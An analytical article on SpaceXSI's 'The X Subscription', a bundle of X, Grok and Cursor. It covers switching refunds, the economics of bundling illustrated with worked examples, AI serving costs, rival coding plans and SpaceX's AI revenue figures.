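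Customers who switch get a fairly generous refund. At checkout, SpaceXSI cancels the Cursor, SuperGrok and paid X subscriptions they are combining and refunds the unused time on each, according to Cursor's *Refunds*. When customers move between old Cursor plans, the credit instead depends on how much AI use is left, regardless of the number of days remaining.

A Pro subscriber who used up the monthly allowance in three days would get no credit for the $20 already paid when upgrading to Pro+. Switching to The X Subscription instead would return about $18, for the remaining 27 days of a 30-day month.

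Before switching, customers must pay for any unbilled extra Cursor use. People who bought Cursor through Apple's App Store must also cancel it themselves and ask Apple for a refund. If they don't cancel, they could pay for two plans. The automatic process does cover Grok Bot subscriptions bought in the iPhone or Android app.

The new plan does not require customers to link a SuperGrok or Premium+ subscription to a Cursor account for Grok Bot, as the old plans do. That link is permanent, and customer support cannot undo it, so customers with several accounts should check which ones they are combining. For example, a programmer who links a personal Grok account to an employer's Cursor account by mistake cannot move the link.

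SpaceXSI also advertises limited-time offers for people who switch, which appear in each customer's billing settings. A large enough discount could make switching worthwhile for a Cursor user who would otherwise keep their current plan.

### How subscribers have reacted

There is little public record of what existing subscribers think of the new terms. The closest evidence is the complaints about Grok Bot's shrinking allowance in late October, but those are about how much the AI costs to run, not the choice between old and new plans.

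A single plan could solve the kind of problem described in an August complaint, *The annual Ultra discount now works against the people who prepaid*. A customer who had paid for a year of Cursor Ultra, at the equivalent of $160 a month, objected to the free Ultra plan for SuperGrok Heavy subscribers. A new Heavy customer got both products for $300 a month. The customer who had prepaid for Ultra would have to spend another $300 to get Heavy, and linking the two added nothing to the Cursor plan. With one subscription for everything, the total people pay no longer depends on which product they bought first.

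*What The X Subscription bundle means for developers* (Owen, 2026) advises programmers to keep their current plans until they can see exactly what each tier includes. The site that published it earns commission on some of the products it links to, but the advice is sensible for Cursor users, who cannot go back once they switch. It is less persuasive for Premium+ subscribers, who pay an extra $10 for each month they wait.

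## Why sell a social network, a chatbot and a coding tool together

A new customer who wants only Cursor now has to pay for Grok and X's extra features as well. SpaceXSI may earn more from one combined price than from separate prices, because people differ in which of the products they would pay for. But most economic research on bundling concerns goods that cost almost nothing to copy. Grok and Cursor use computing power every time someone gives them a task, so the plan's profit depends heavily on keeping computing costs down.

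### Bundles and ties

In the 1960s, the economist George Stigler studied film distributors that sold cinemas packages of films. Adams and Yellen (1976), in *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly*, built the model that later work starts from. In their model, a single company sells two products. Each customer wants at most one of each and has a maximum price they would pay for each, which the company cannot observe.

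*Multiproduct Monopoly, Commodity Bundling, and Correlation of Values* (McAfee, McMillan and Whinston, 1989) sets out three options. The company can price each product separately, sell the products only together (a pure bundle), or sell them both ways, with a package price that differs from the sum of the single prices (a mixed bundle).

In a tie, a company sells one product only to customers who agree to buy another. For example, a printer maker might sell printers only to people who agree to buy its ink, while selling the ink to anyone. A pure bundle is a tie in both directions, because customers cannot get either product without the other.

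For new customers, The X Subscription is a pure bundle in four paid sizes. Existing customers have a mixed bundle, since their single-product plans continue alongside the combined one. The mixed bundle is temporary because fewer people remain on the old plans each time someone switches or cancels. The plan also has something close to a one-way tie, since a programmer who wants to use an Anthropic key in Cursor must first buy Premium, which includes Grok and the X features. Anthropic itself sells Claude to anyone.

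SpaceXSI's decision to stop offering new customers the separate plans is slightly puzzling. In the standard model, selling products both together and separately never earns less than selling them only as a bundle. Suppose a bundle costs $40 and leaving out one product saves the company $12. If the company also sells the smaller package for $28, it earns the same profit from anyone who switches to it, and it may attract people who found $40 too expensive.

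However, the model leaves out the cost of running many plans at once. SpaceXSI's older plans had overlapping Grok Bot allowances and permanent account links, which confused customers and presumably took up support staff's time. Cursor Pro also included an allowance for Claude, which gave SpaceXSI another reason to stop selling that plan.

### An example with three customers

The table shows the most that three imaginary people would pay each month for each product.

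| Customer | X | Grok | Cursor | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | $30 | $10 | $0 | $40 |
| Chatbot user | $5 | $30 | $5 | $40 |
| Programmer | $0 | $10 | $30 | $40 |

Suppose the company charges $30 for each product. The creator buys X, the chatbot user buys Grok and the programmer buys Cursor, so the company takes in $90. Lower prices wouldn't raise that total. At $5, X would have two buyers but bring in only $10, and at $10, Grok would have three buyers and still bring in $30.

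All three people buy the bundle at $40, which brings in $120. That is $30 more than selling the products separately, because the bundle price also includes smaller amounts that people would pay for the other products, such as the programmer's $10 for Grok.

The example works so well because the people who value one product most tend to value the others least. McAfee and colleagues proved that a mixed bundle can raise profits without this pattern, although early examples had suggested it was necessary. Suppose a company already sells two products at their most profitable separate prices, then offers a small discount for buying both. People who were already buying both pay a little less, while some who were buying only one add the other. If people's values for the two products are unrelated, the gain from extra sales of one product offsets the loss from the discount, and the extra sales of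 the other are additional profit.

*Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) extended the theory to bundles of hundreds or thousands of digital products. A seller can predict what someone would pay for a thousand news articles much more accurately than what they would pay for one, because the articles they love and the ones they ignore average out. If the products' values are unrelated and equally variable, the spread of the average value falls with the square root of the number of products. With a hundred products, the spread is a tenth of what it is for one, but with three it is still about 58%.

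SpaceXSI therefore gets little of this benefit from a handful of products. A small bundle can do worse than separate sales when copies cost nothing to make. In one of Bakos and Brynjolfsson's examples, 90% of people would pay $10 for a product and the rest would pay $1. Each product sells to 90% of people at $10, but a $20 bundle of two sells only to the 81% who would pay $10 for each.

### How serving costs change the result

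Now suppose Grok costs the company $8 a month for each person who uses it, and Cursor costs $12. For simplicity, X costs nothing extra. (In reality, SpaceXSI gives up some advertising revenue when it shows subscribers fewer ads.)

If the products are sold separately, Grok and Cursor have one user each, so the AI costs $20 and the profit is $70. If all three people buy the bundle and use everything, the AI costs $60 and the profit falls to $60.

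| How the company sells | Revenue | AI cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, at $30 each | $90 | $20 | $70 |
| $40 bundle, everyone uses everything | $120 | $60 | $60 |
| $40 bundle, the creator never opens Cursor | $120 | $48 | $72 |
| $40 bundle, AI cost capped at $12 a person | $120 | $36 | $84 |

The bundle loses its advantage because it gives people products they value at less than the cost of serving them. The chatbot user would pay only $5 for Cursor, but their use of it costs the company $12. The creator would pay nothing for Cursor but might still try it, since the monthly fee already covers it.

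Bakos and Brynjolfsson reach the same conclusion more generally. If the amounts people would pay for each product are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a two-product bundle becomes less profitable than separate sales once each product costs 14% of that maximum to supply. In the example, Grok's cost is 27% of the most anyone would pay for it, and Cursor's is 40%. Bakos and Brynjolfsson expected large bundles to suit digital goods better than physical ones, which cost more to reproduce. An AI subscription is digital, but its costs are closer to those of a physical product.

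The bundle in the example beats separate sales only if the AI costs less than about $16.70 a person on average. A $12 cap guarantees that, however much the creator experiments with Cursor. SpaceXSI's shared weekly pool limits the company's costs in the same way. If use of both products were unlimited, the company would be exposed to the full cost of each.

But the cap has to control heavy use without making the plan much less attractive to ordinary subscribers. The $84 profit assumes that everyone would still pay $40. If the cap made the bundle worth $5 less to each person, SpaceXSI would have to charge $35 to keep all three subscribers, and its profit would fall to $69, just below the profit from separate sales.

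Cheaper models can help without imposing a limit that users notice. If Grok and Cursor cost half as much to run in the example, the uncapped bundle would earn $90 even if everyone used everything, compared with $80 from separate sales. Cutting running costs by just over a quarter would be enough for the bundle to earn more than separate sales.

SpaceXSI has more control over these costs with its own models than with Claude, because Anthropic sets Claude's price, which may include a profit.

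Charging separately for outside models also keeps the heaviest Claude users from raising the cost of the bundle. Bakos and Brynjolfsson describe a similar practice in cable television, where companies include hundreds of films in a package but sell prize fights individually because a few viewers will pay a lot for them. Programmers who depend on Claude are a similar group, but their use also costs SpaceXSI more.

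### SpaceXSI's own reasons

SpaceXSI presented the plan as the first AI subscription to support "the full path from thinking and creating to building and sharing". For example, a person could plan an app with Grok, build it in Cursor and promote it on X. If the products are more useful together, people will pay more for the bundle than for the same products bought separately. The three-customer example leaves out this reason for combining them.

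This fits independent developers who find their customers on X. It is less convincing for someone who writes internal software for a bank and has nothing to share. Grok's Build feature and Cursor also overlap because both write code, so a person who has one may have less use for the other.

Convenience is another reason. Smith describes SpaceX as wanting to be the "single line item" for a customer's coding tool, chatbot and social account. One bill saves customers some effort, and the bundle may introduce them to products they would not have looked for. *Not Ready for Prime Time?* (Kobayashi, 2005), a survey of research on bundling, criticizes economists' models for ignoring obvious reasons why companies discount bundles. The models also often assume that the seller has a monopoly in some market, whereas Grok and Cursor both have strong rivals.

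Begeek's *The X Subscription* (2026) interprets the plan as an attempt to clarify the offer and win more subscribers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The prices support this view. In the three-customer example, the company charges more for the bundle than for any single product, but SpaceXSI charges $30 for Premium, the same as SuperGrok cost alone and less than X Premium+. It earns more per person from former Cursor Pro subscribers, but otherwise it needs more subscribers or longer subscriptions to increase revenue.

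In the example, the bundle would need a fourth subscriber to earn more than separate sales. At $30, with the AI cost capped at $12, three subscribers would produce a profit of $54, compared with $70 from separate sales. A fourth would raise the bundle's profit to $72. That person might value each product at $12, too little to buy any of them for $30 but enough to buy all three for that price.

#### Computing power and cheaper models

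SpaceX's stated reasons for buying Cursor had more to do with computing than convenience. According to International Business Times' *10 Reasons Why SpaceX Spent $60 Billion to Acquire AI Coding Startup*, the company told investors that Cursor fitted its strategy to vertically integrate "compute infrastructure, models, and applications". Vertical integration means owning several stages of production, in this case the data centers, the models that run in them and the products people pay for.

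Cursor also expected access to SpaceX's computers to make its models "more economical to run". ABI Research, a market research firm, reports that an agreement made before the purchase called for training Composer 2.5 on SpaceX's Colossus supercomputer. Composer 2.5 is now the cheapest of Cursor's own models.

Cursor's coding data may also help SpaceXSI improve Grok. Granda (2026) points out in *SpaceX x Cursor*, a PitchBook note, that Cursor trained the original Composer on data from its own users. A larger audience could supply more examples of which suggestions programmers accept or reject. But privacy settings limit what the company can collect, and businesses with sensitive code are the least likely to share it.

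#### The India plan

Cursor tested a cheap plan built on its own models before The X Subscription existed. It launched Cursor Start in India on 27 July 2026 for 649 rupees (about $7) a month. *Cursor's $7 India plan runs on its own AI models* (Popa, 2026) reports that this was the company's first local price. Subscribers could use Composer and Grok 4.5, but not the OpenAI and Anthropic models available on the $20 Pro plan.

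India was already Cursor's third-largest market and had its highest concentration of power users. Cursor's user base there had tripled in a year to more than three million developers. Simon Green, who ran Cursor's business in Asia-Pacific and Japan, said the plan was sustainable and was not being sold below cost to attract customers. Popa attributes the plan's sustainability to the choice of models, because renting the most expensive ones makes cheap plans lose money.

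Start is a close precedent for Plus. Both cost less than half as much as Cursor Pro and limit subscribers to Cursor's own group of models. The comparison suggests SpaceXSI could offer Plus at $8 without necessarily losing money on its AI.

But there is little evidence that Start was profitable. Green gave no figure for what a subscriber cost, and Cursor sold the plan for only eleven weeks before The X Subscription replaced it for new customers. Start also left out X's paid features and the full Grok app, so the Plus fee, which is roughly the same, has to cover more.

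#### What the computers could earn elsewhere

Serving subscribers costs SpaceX money even though it owns the computers. The company also rents computing capacity to others, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists computing leases and reported deals with Anthropic and Google among the sources of its AI revenue. If a paying tenant is waiting, every hour a GPU spends answering a subscriber costs SpaceX the rent it could have charged, but if the GPU would otherwise be idle, the cost is mostly electricity.

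Digital Applied (2026) reports that SpaceX's stock market filing disclosed a deal under which Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029. SpaceX would need about 42 million Premium subscribers to collect that much in monthly fees. It can serve both Anthropic and its subscribers if it has enough GPUs, but the two compete for any spare capacity.

Musk's complaint in October that the cost of Grok Bot was unsustainable shows that an AI product can be expensive to run even on a company's own computers. SpaceXSI's own models reduce its payments to other companies but do not remove the need for a cap.

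### Do enough people want more than one product?

One objection to the bundle is that most people who post on X will never open a code editor. About one in five of X's monthly users used Grok's AI features in March, so those two audiences overlap somewhat. But even five million Cursor users would equal less than 1% of the 550 million people who use X and Grok each month.

Bakos and Brynjolfsson partly support this objection. They find little benefit in bundling a product that some people would buy at one high price and everyone else values at zero, because the company can already charge the interested people that price. They also calculate that if 99% of people have no use for each product and the other 1% have values spread evenly up to a maximum, a cost of 0.41% of that maximum per product is enough to make bundling unprofitable. If the keenest buyer would pay $200 a month for a product,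 the limit would be 82 cents. The figure appears to apply to very large bundles, so it is only a rough guide to a plan with a few products.

The best reply is that this calculation includes the seller's cost of supplying every product, whether or not the customer uses it. That makes sense for printed books, but an X user who never opens Cursor adds almost nothing to SpaceXSI's computing bill.

If no one wanted more than one of the products, the bundle would make little difference. Suppose each person in the example valued one product at $30 and the other two at nothing. A $30 bundle would bring in $90, the same as separate sales, and the AI cost would stay the same as long as people ignored the products they didn't want.

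Tiers also help when groups of customers differ in a predictable way. Bakos and Brynjolfsson recommend offering these customers a menu of bundles instead of one, so that they reveal their group by what they choose. They suggest that people who value stock prices less might accept delayed data for a lower fee. Plus similarly offers slower responses and a small allowance to people who mainly want X, while a programmer who needs cloud agents will choose a higher tier.

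However, the bundle may drive away some programmers. Someone who valued Cursor Pro at $25 and had no interest in X or the Grok app would have bought it for $20, but now has to choose between restricted coding for $8 and the full editor for $30. The overlap objection is strongest for customers like this. Combining Grok and Cursor makes more sense than adding X, because many programmers also use a chatbot and both products can run on the same models.

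### Could X's reputation put programmers off?

Some programmers may dislike X or Musk enough to avoid a plan named after the social network. Grok also has a reputation problem after some countries blocked it over sexualized deepfakes. Companies might also hesitate to buy their staff a coding tool that comes with social media features.

The usual theory of bundling assumes that customers can ignore anything they do not want, so an extra product never makes a bundle less valuable. Bakos and Brynjolfsson warn that the benefits of bundling can disappear when some customers would rather not have part of the bundle, such as pornography or advertisements.

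In the three-customer example, even moderate dislike of X can make the bundle less profitable than separate sales. Suppose the programmer would need a $10 discount to accept a connection with X, so the bundle is worth only $30 to them. If the company keeps the price at $40, it loses the programmer, and its capped profit falls from $84 to $56. If it cuts the price to $30 for everyone, its profit is $54. Separate sales would still earn $70, because the programmer could buy Cursor alone.

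Subscribers do not have to post on X or display a checkmark. SpaceX has owned Cursor since August, so a programmer who refuses to give Musk's companies money would object to Cursor even if SpaceXSI sold it separately. The bundle can deter additional customers only if they accept Musk as the owner but dislike X.

That group may be small, but no public evidence shows its size. Cancellations by Cursor customers would not show it either, because the loss of GPT and the higher price for Claude users gave people other reasons to leave. A survey of programmers who considered the plan and rejected it would be more useful.

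### Can Cursor stay neutral?

The most serious objection is that ownership by an AI company undermines one of Cursor's main advantages, the freedom to choose whichever model works best. Granda called this freedom Cursor's strongest protection against competitors, and warned in April that SpaceX would presumably push users towards Grok and risk alienating the people who made Cursor valuable. ABI Research also said that the choice of models helped set Cursor apart.

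Part of that warning has come true. OpenAI said it would withdraw its models because of the new owner. Subscribers can still choose between several companies' models, but they get Grok from their pool and pay extra for Claude.

SpaceXSI's defenders can point to the outside models that remain available, including Claude and Gemini. Neutrality was also expensive for Cursor as an independent company, because it had to pay model makers that were building rival coding tools. It could not keep its prices low indefinitely if those companies raised theirs.

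IDC also argues that a company that designs a model and an editor together can adjust how the model finds files, uses tools and checks its work. This may give better results than an editor that has to work with every model, though IDC still sees value in letting programmers choose different models for different tasks. IDC thinks observers underestimated Grok 4.6, which had gained meaningful use among Cursor's customers, but it gives no usage figures.

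The argument for integration depends on Grok handling most jobs as well as Claude. If it does, many programmers will accept a less neutral editor in return for a larger allowance. If it doesn't, the bundle gives them a cheap model they do not want and makes the one they prefer more expensive.

A bundle can help a weaker product survive this comparison for a while. Bakos and Brynjolfsson note that a lower-quality product inside a bundle can win more customers than a better one sold outside it. A programmer who already pays for Premium may use Grok because it costs nothing extra. That would increase Grok's usage without showing that programmers preferred it. A fairer test would be how often they choose Grok after the weekly pool runs out, when they have to pay for every model.

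## Rival subscriptions and the commercial results so far

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub all sell coding plans that compete with The X Subscription. Their allowances are hard to compare with SpaceXSI's because the companies measure AI use differently. SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the plan went on sale after the third quarter ended. Most of the increase probably came from renting computers to other AI companies.

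### What the rivals offer

OpenAI's coding agent is Codex, Anthropic's is Claude Code, Google's is Antigravity and GitHub's is Copilot. TokenPlans tracks fixed-price coding subscriptions from 31 providers, including these four. Like SpaceXSI, OpenAI combines a chatbot with a coding agent, since people can sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account. The paid features on X are the only part of SpaceXSI's plan that no rival can match.

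The plans differ most in whose models they offer. IDC separates tools built closely around one company's models from tools that let programmers choose. The first group includes Codex, which OpenAI designs around its GPT models, and Claude Code, which Anthropic can design around Claude. Cursor belongs to the second group. IDC expects the choice between the two approaches to shape Copilot and Antigravity as well, and sees no decisive leader among the combinations of model and tool.

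Copilot subscribers can use Claude within their monthly allowance, although the subscriber mentioned earlier used up a whole month's allowance on two expensive requests. Copilot suits someone who occasionally wants Claude for a hard problem. Someone who runs long Claude sessions every day will pay extra with either Copilot or Premium.

Cursor was still adding outside models after OpenAI announced its withdrawal. On 20 September, TokenPlans recorded that Cursor had added Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, at $1.25 per million input tokens, $0.15 for cached input and $4.25 for output. At those prices, the afternoon coding job used in earlier examples would cost $1.80, less than half the $4.10 it would cost with Grok 4.7 once the pool is empty.

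Anthropic's own plans are a better starting point for someone who wants only Claude. In July 2025, Anthropic's top plan cost $200 a month, ten times the price of its entry plan, and gave 20 times the use. That implies an entry price of $20. If that price still holds, the entry plan costs $10 less than Premium and includes some Claude use, while Premium costs $30 and charges the list price for every Claude request. Paying the extra money makes sense only for someone who also wants Cursor's editor, Grok or the X features.

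### Why the allowances cannot be compared

SpaceXSI's Ultra tier offers 50 times the use of Plus, while Anthropic's $200 plan in 2025 offered 20 times the use of its $20 plan. Ultra does not necessarily allow more use than Anthropic's plan, because the multiples apply to different base amounts, and SpaceXSI does not publish the amount for Plus.

Some smaller companies publish usage figures that let a buyer estimate how much work a plan covers. TokenPlans lists a $12 plan from NanoGPT, a service that resells many models, with 60 million input tokens a week. Some models count double, which cuts the allowance to 30 million. The afternoon job uses 5.5 million input tokens, so the plan would cover about ten such jobs a week, or five with a model that counts double, assuming that cached text counts in full. TokenPlans still advises against the plan for heavy coding because agents send so much text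 that they quickly exhaust the limit.

Another small provider, Chutes, measures use in dollars. Its $10 and $20 plans include $50 and $100 of use at its pay-as-you-go prices. This is clearer than a multiple of an unknown amount, but the company can still shrink the allowance by raising those prices. In the second half of August, Chutes raised the input price of one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, from $0.14 to $0.44 per million tokens. This reduced what the $50 allowance could buy from about 357 million of the model's input tokens to about 114 million, while the plan's price and stated value stayed the same.

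The most reliable way to compare two plans is to give both services the same week of real work, then check how much of each allowance is left and how many jobs succeeded. Even published token counts are not enough for a comparison, because a weak model may do less useful work per token than a strong one.

Terms also change often. TokenPlans counted eight changes to OpenAI's plans in the 90 days to 20 September, nine to Cursor's, three to xAI's, two each to Google's and Copilot's, and one to Anthropic's, although its log began only on 2 August and so covers about seven weeks. It classed none of these as a change for the worse, and it treats the counts as a sign of activity rather than a verdict. The changes suggest that the large companies were competing to offer more generous terms just before SpaceXSI launched its plan, so an allowance that looked good in October may look ordinary a few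 months later.

### How good are the included models?

The weekly pool covers Grok and Composer, so its value depends on how well those models work. IDC judged in September that Grok 4.6 was underrated, based on Cursor customers' use of it to write and review code, find faults and carry out long agent tasks. IDC also said that Grok 4.6 lacked the track record of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in software that people already rely on.

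IDC gives no test scores, and adoption is a doubtful measure of quality here. The older Cursor plans had a separate allowance for Cursor's own models, so programmers may have chosen Grok partly to save their allowance for Claude and GPT. The comparison is also out of date, because SpaceXSI has since released Grok 4.7, OpenAI has released Astra, and Cursor now lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

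An independent test of Grok 4.7 would be better evidence, but buyers would need to check which settings the testers used. Testers often run a model at its highest effort, while Cursor fixes effort at medium for Plus subscribers. A high score could come from a slower, more expensive setting than the one an $8 subscriber gets.

A rough calculation shows how much quality matters. Suppose a programmer spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt at a job, and repeats the job until it succeeds. Each attempt with Opus 5.5 also costs $5 in tokens, and Opus succeeds 90% of the time. Grok costs nothing extra while the pool lasts. The average cost of a finished job is:

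cost per finished job = (token charge + checking time) ÷ success rate

For Opus, that is $15 ÷ 0.9, or $16.67. Grok costs the same at a 60% success rate, because $10 ÷ 0.6 is also $16.67. Grok can therefore fail almost four times as often as Opus and still cost this programmer less.

If each check takes $30 worth of time, Opus costs $38.89 per finished job, and Grok must succeed 77% of the time to match it. The free tokens matter less when a programmer's time is worth more. The pool is most valuable for work that is quick to check, such as a change that the project's automatic tests can verify. For fixing a subtle fault in a payment system, a stronger model could easily be worth its price.

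### SpaceX's AI revenue and losses

SpaceX reports Grok, X, Cursor and its rented computing capacity as one segment, which it renamed Super Intelligence in October. The segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025, according to the investor Tunguz, who attributes the loss to building the Colossus data centers and training Grok. Its revenue that year was about $3.2 billion, calculated by subtracting Starlink and rocket launches from the company total in *Cursor Makes AI Surpass Starlink and Launch*, an analysis by the private research firm Sacra.

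The segment's operating loss shrank from $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $1.26 billion in the second, according to Fortune (2026). The segment also reported a second-quarter profit of $1.15 billion in adjusted EBITDA, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Adjusted EBITDA leaves out depreciation, the yearly loss in value of equipment such as GPUs. GPUs are one of the largest costs of an AI business, so the operating loss is more informative.

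Revenue then jumped from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third, above the $6.47 billion that Gerut says analysts had expected. The segment probably made an operating profit too, and two separate estimates support this.

One way to estimate the AI segment's operating profit is to start from the company's total. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, of which the Connectivity segment, which includes Starlink, made $2.37 billion. Rockets and AI together therefore made the remaining $0.42 billion. The rocket business lost $542 million in the second quarter, and if it lost money again in the third, the AI segment made more than $0.42 billion.

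The second estimate uses the change over a year. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that revenue rose from $813 million to $7.56 billion while costs rose by $4.6 billion, so the operating result improved by about $2.1 billion. The segment lost an average of $1.6 billion a quarter in 2025. If its loss in the third quarter of that year was typical, it made a profit of around $0.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

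Neither estimate means that the business brought in more cash than it spent. The segment spent $16.4 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets during the quarter, more than twice its revenue. That spending will reduce operating profit gradually over the years SpaceX uses the equipment.

### How much of the growth came from Cursor?

SpaceX attributed the increase over the year mainly to new cloud agreements (renting out computers), the purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok. EconoTimes gives only two parts of the segment's revenue: $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure", which combines subscriptions with the rental deals.

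SpaceX's restated accounts for 2025 include xAI and X, so buying them did not inflate the comparison with that year. But SpaceX bought Cursor from outside owners, so the accounts include Cursor's sales only from 14 August, for the last 48 days of the third quarter.

Sacra estimates that Cursor's revenue was running at about $4 billion a year by May. At that rate, 48 days would bring in roughly $0.5 billion. PitchBook's April figure of $2 billion a year would give half as much. The estimates are only a month apart, so one may rest on older information, but Cursor was also growing very quickly, from a yearly rate that Sacra puts at $100 million at the end of 2024.

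| Third-quarter AI revenue | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $0.54 billion | Company figure |
| Cursor, from 14 August | About $0.5 billion | Outside estimate |
| Rented computers, Grok, X subscriptions and other sales | About $6.5 billion | Remainder |
| Total | $7.56 billion | Company figure |

Cursor therefore accounts for about a tenth of the $5 billion increase over the second quarter. SpaceX gained that revenue by buying Cursor, and the rest of the increase came from businesses it already owned.

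Most of the remainder is probably rent. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, which Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) also reports, or $3.75 billion in a full quarter. Sacra estimates that the Anthropic and Google contracts together are worth roughly $26 billion a year, or $6.5 billion a quarter. That would account for the entire remainder, leaving nothing for Grok or X subscriptions. Both clearly bring in some money, so presumably either the contracts were not yet running at their full rate or Sacra's estimate is too high. The published figures are too coarse to show whether Grok's own sales grew between the two quarters.

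The second-quarter results show the products' sales more clearly because Cursor was not yet part of the company. SiliconANGLE reports $1.6 billion of revenue from cloud agreements. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* gives a similar figure, with one customer, apparently Anthropic, supplying 19.5% of SpaceX's $7.8 billion in total revenue, or about $1.5 billion. Apart from the cloud agreements, the AI segment took in about $0.96 billion, including revenue from Grok and X. A year earlier, the whole segment took in $737 million. If it had no comparable cloud agreements then, its other sales grew by about 30%, far less than the 247% growth SpaceX reported for the segment.

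### How many people were paying before the launch?

SpaceX says Starlink had 13.6 million consumer subscribers at the end of September, 1.6 million more than in June. EconoTimes includes these numbers in its summary of the third-quarter filing but gives no subscriber numbers for X, Grok or Cursor. The figure of 550 million monthly users for X and Grok includes people who use them for free.

Second-quarter revenue gives a rough upper limit on the number of subscribers. If advertising brought in about as much as in the third quarter, roughly $0.42 billion of the $0.96 billion came from X and Grok subscriptions, API fees and any other sales. If all of that were subscriptions, it would be $140 million a month, equivalent to about 4.7 million people paying $30 or 17.5 million paying $8. The 17.5 million would be about 3% of the 550 million monthly users. The true share is probably lower, although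 cheaper plans such as X's $3 Basic tier could raise the count.

Cursor's subscriber count is harder to estimate because its revenue mixes individual plans, company seats and extra charges for heavy use. It had more than a million daily users in April, but that includes people on the free version. Dividing its revenue by the $20 price of Pro would greatly overstate the number of subscribers, since a company with a large contract may pay far more than $20 for each programmer.

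### What the figures since October show

SpaceX published its third-quarter results on 20 October, eight days after the plan went on sale. The results cannot show the plan's effect, because SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) covers the period up to 30 September. Neither Gerut nor EconoTimes reports how many people subscribed to it. Musk also presented the results in a livestream, where executives sometimes give numbers missing from the filing.

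The closest available measure of take-up is the 800,000 paid weekly users of Grok Bot reported around the start of November. New customers need at least Premium to use Grok Bot, so the figure is some evidence of demand for the more expensive tiers. But people on several older plans could also use it, and many of them may have subscribed long before October. The figure also excludes anyone who bought Premium for Cursor or X and did not open Grok Bot that week.

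If all 800,000 had paid $30 a month, they would have brought in $72 million a quarter, about 1% of the AI segment's third-quarter revenue. The plan would need about 8.4 million new Premium subscribers to add 10% to that revenue, so a successful launch might barely show in the segment's total.

The fourth-quarter results will be the first to include the plan, which was on sale for 81 of the quarter's 92 days. Other changes will also affect the "solutions and infrastructure" total. SpaceX will have owned Cursor for the whole quarter instead of 48 days, which adds about $0.5 billion at Sacra's estimated rate even if Cursor gains no customers. New rental deals could add far more. Anyone crediting the plan with a rise in that total would first have to subtract both amounts.

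The notes to SpaceX's accounts may show how much revenue Cursor has brought in since SpaceX bought it, because American accounting rules generally require a public company to disclose this for a large acquisition. That figure would replace the outside estimates and give a starting point for measuring Cursor's later growth.

The clearest evidence that the plan is working would be a count of new paying customers that excludes existing subscribers who switched. Many people who switch pay the same as before or less, so SpaceX could announce millions of subscribers to The X Subscription without earning any more. Cancellation rates would also be useful, because a bundle can pay off by keeping customers longer even if it attracts few new ones.

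Advertising revenue is easier to follow because SpaceX reports it separately. The last figure before the launch was $538 million, for the third quarter. If many people upgrade to see fewer ads, SpaceX might lose some of that income, which would partly offset the new subscription fees. Advertising is usually strong in the fourth quarter, so the fairest comparison for that quarter's revenue is with the fourth quarter of 2025.
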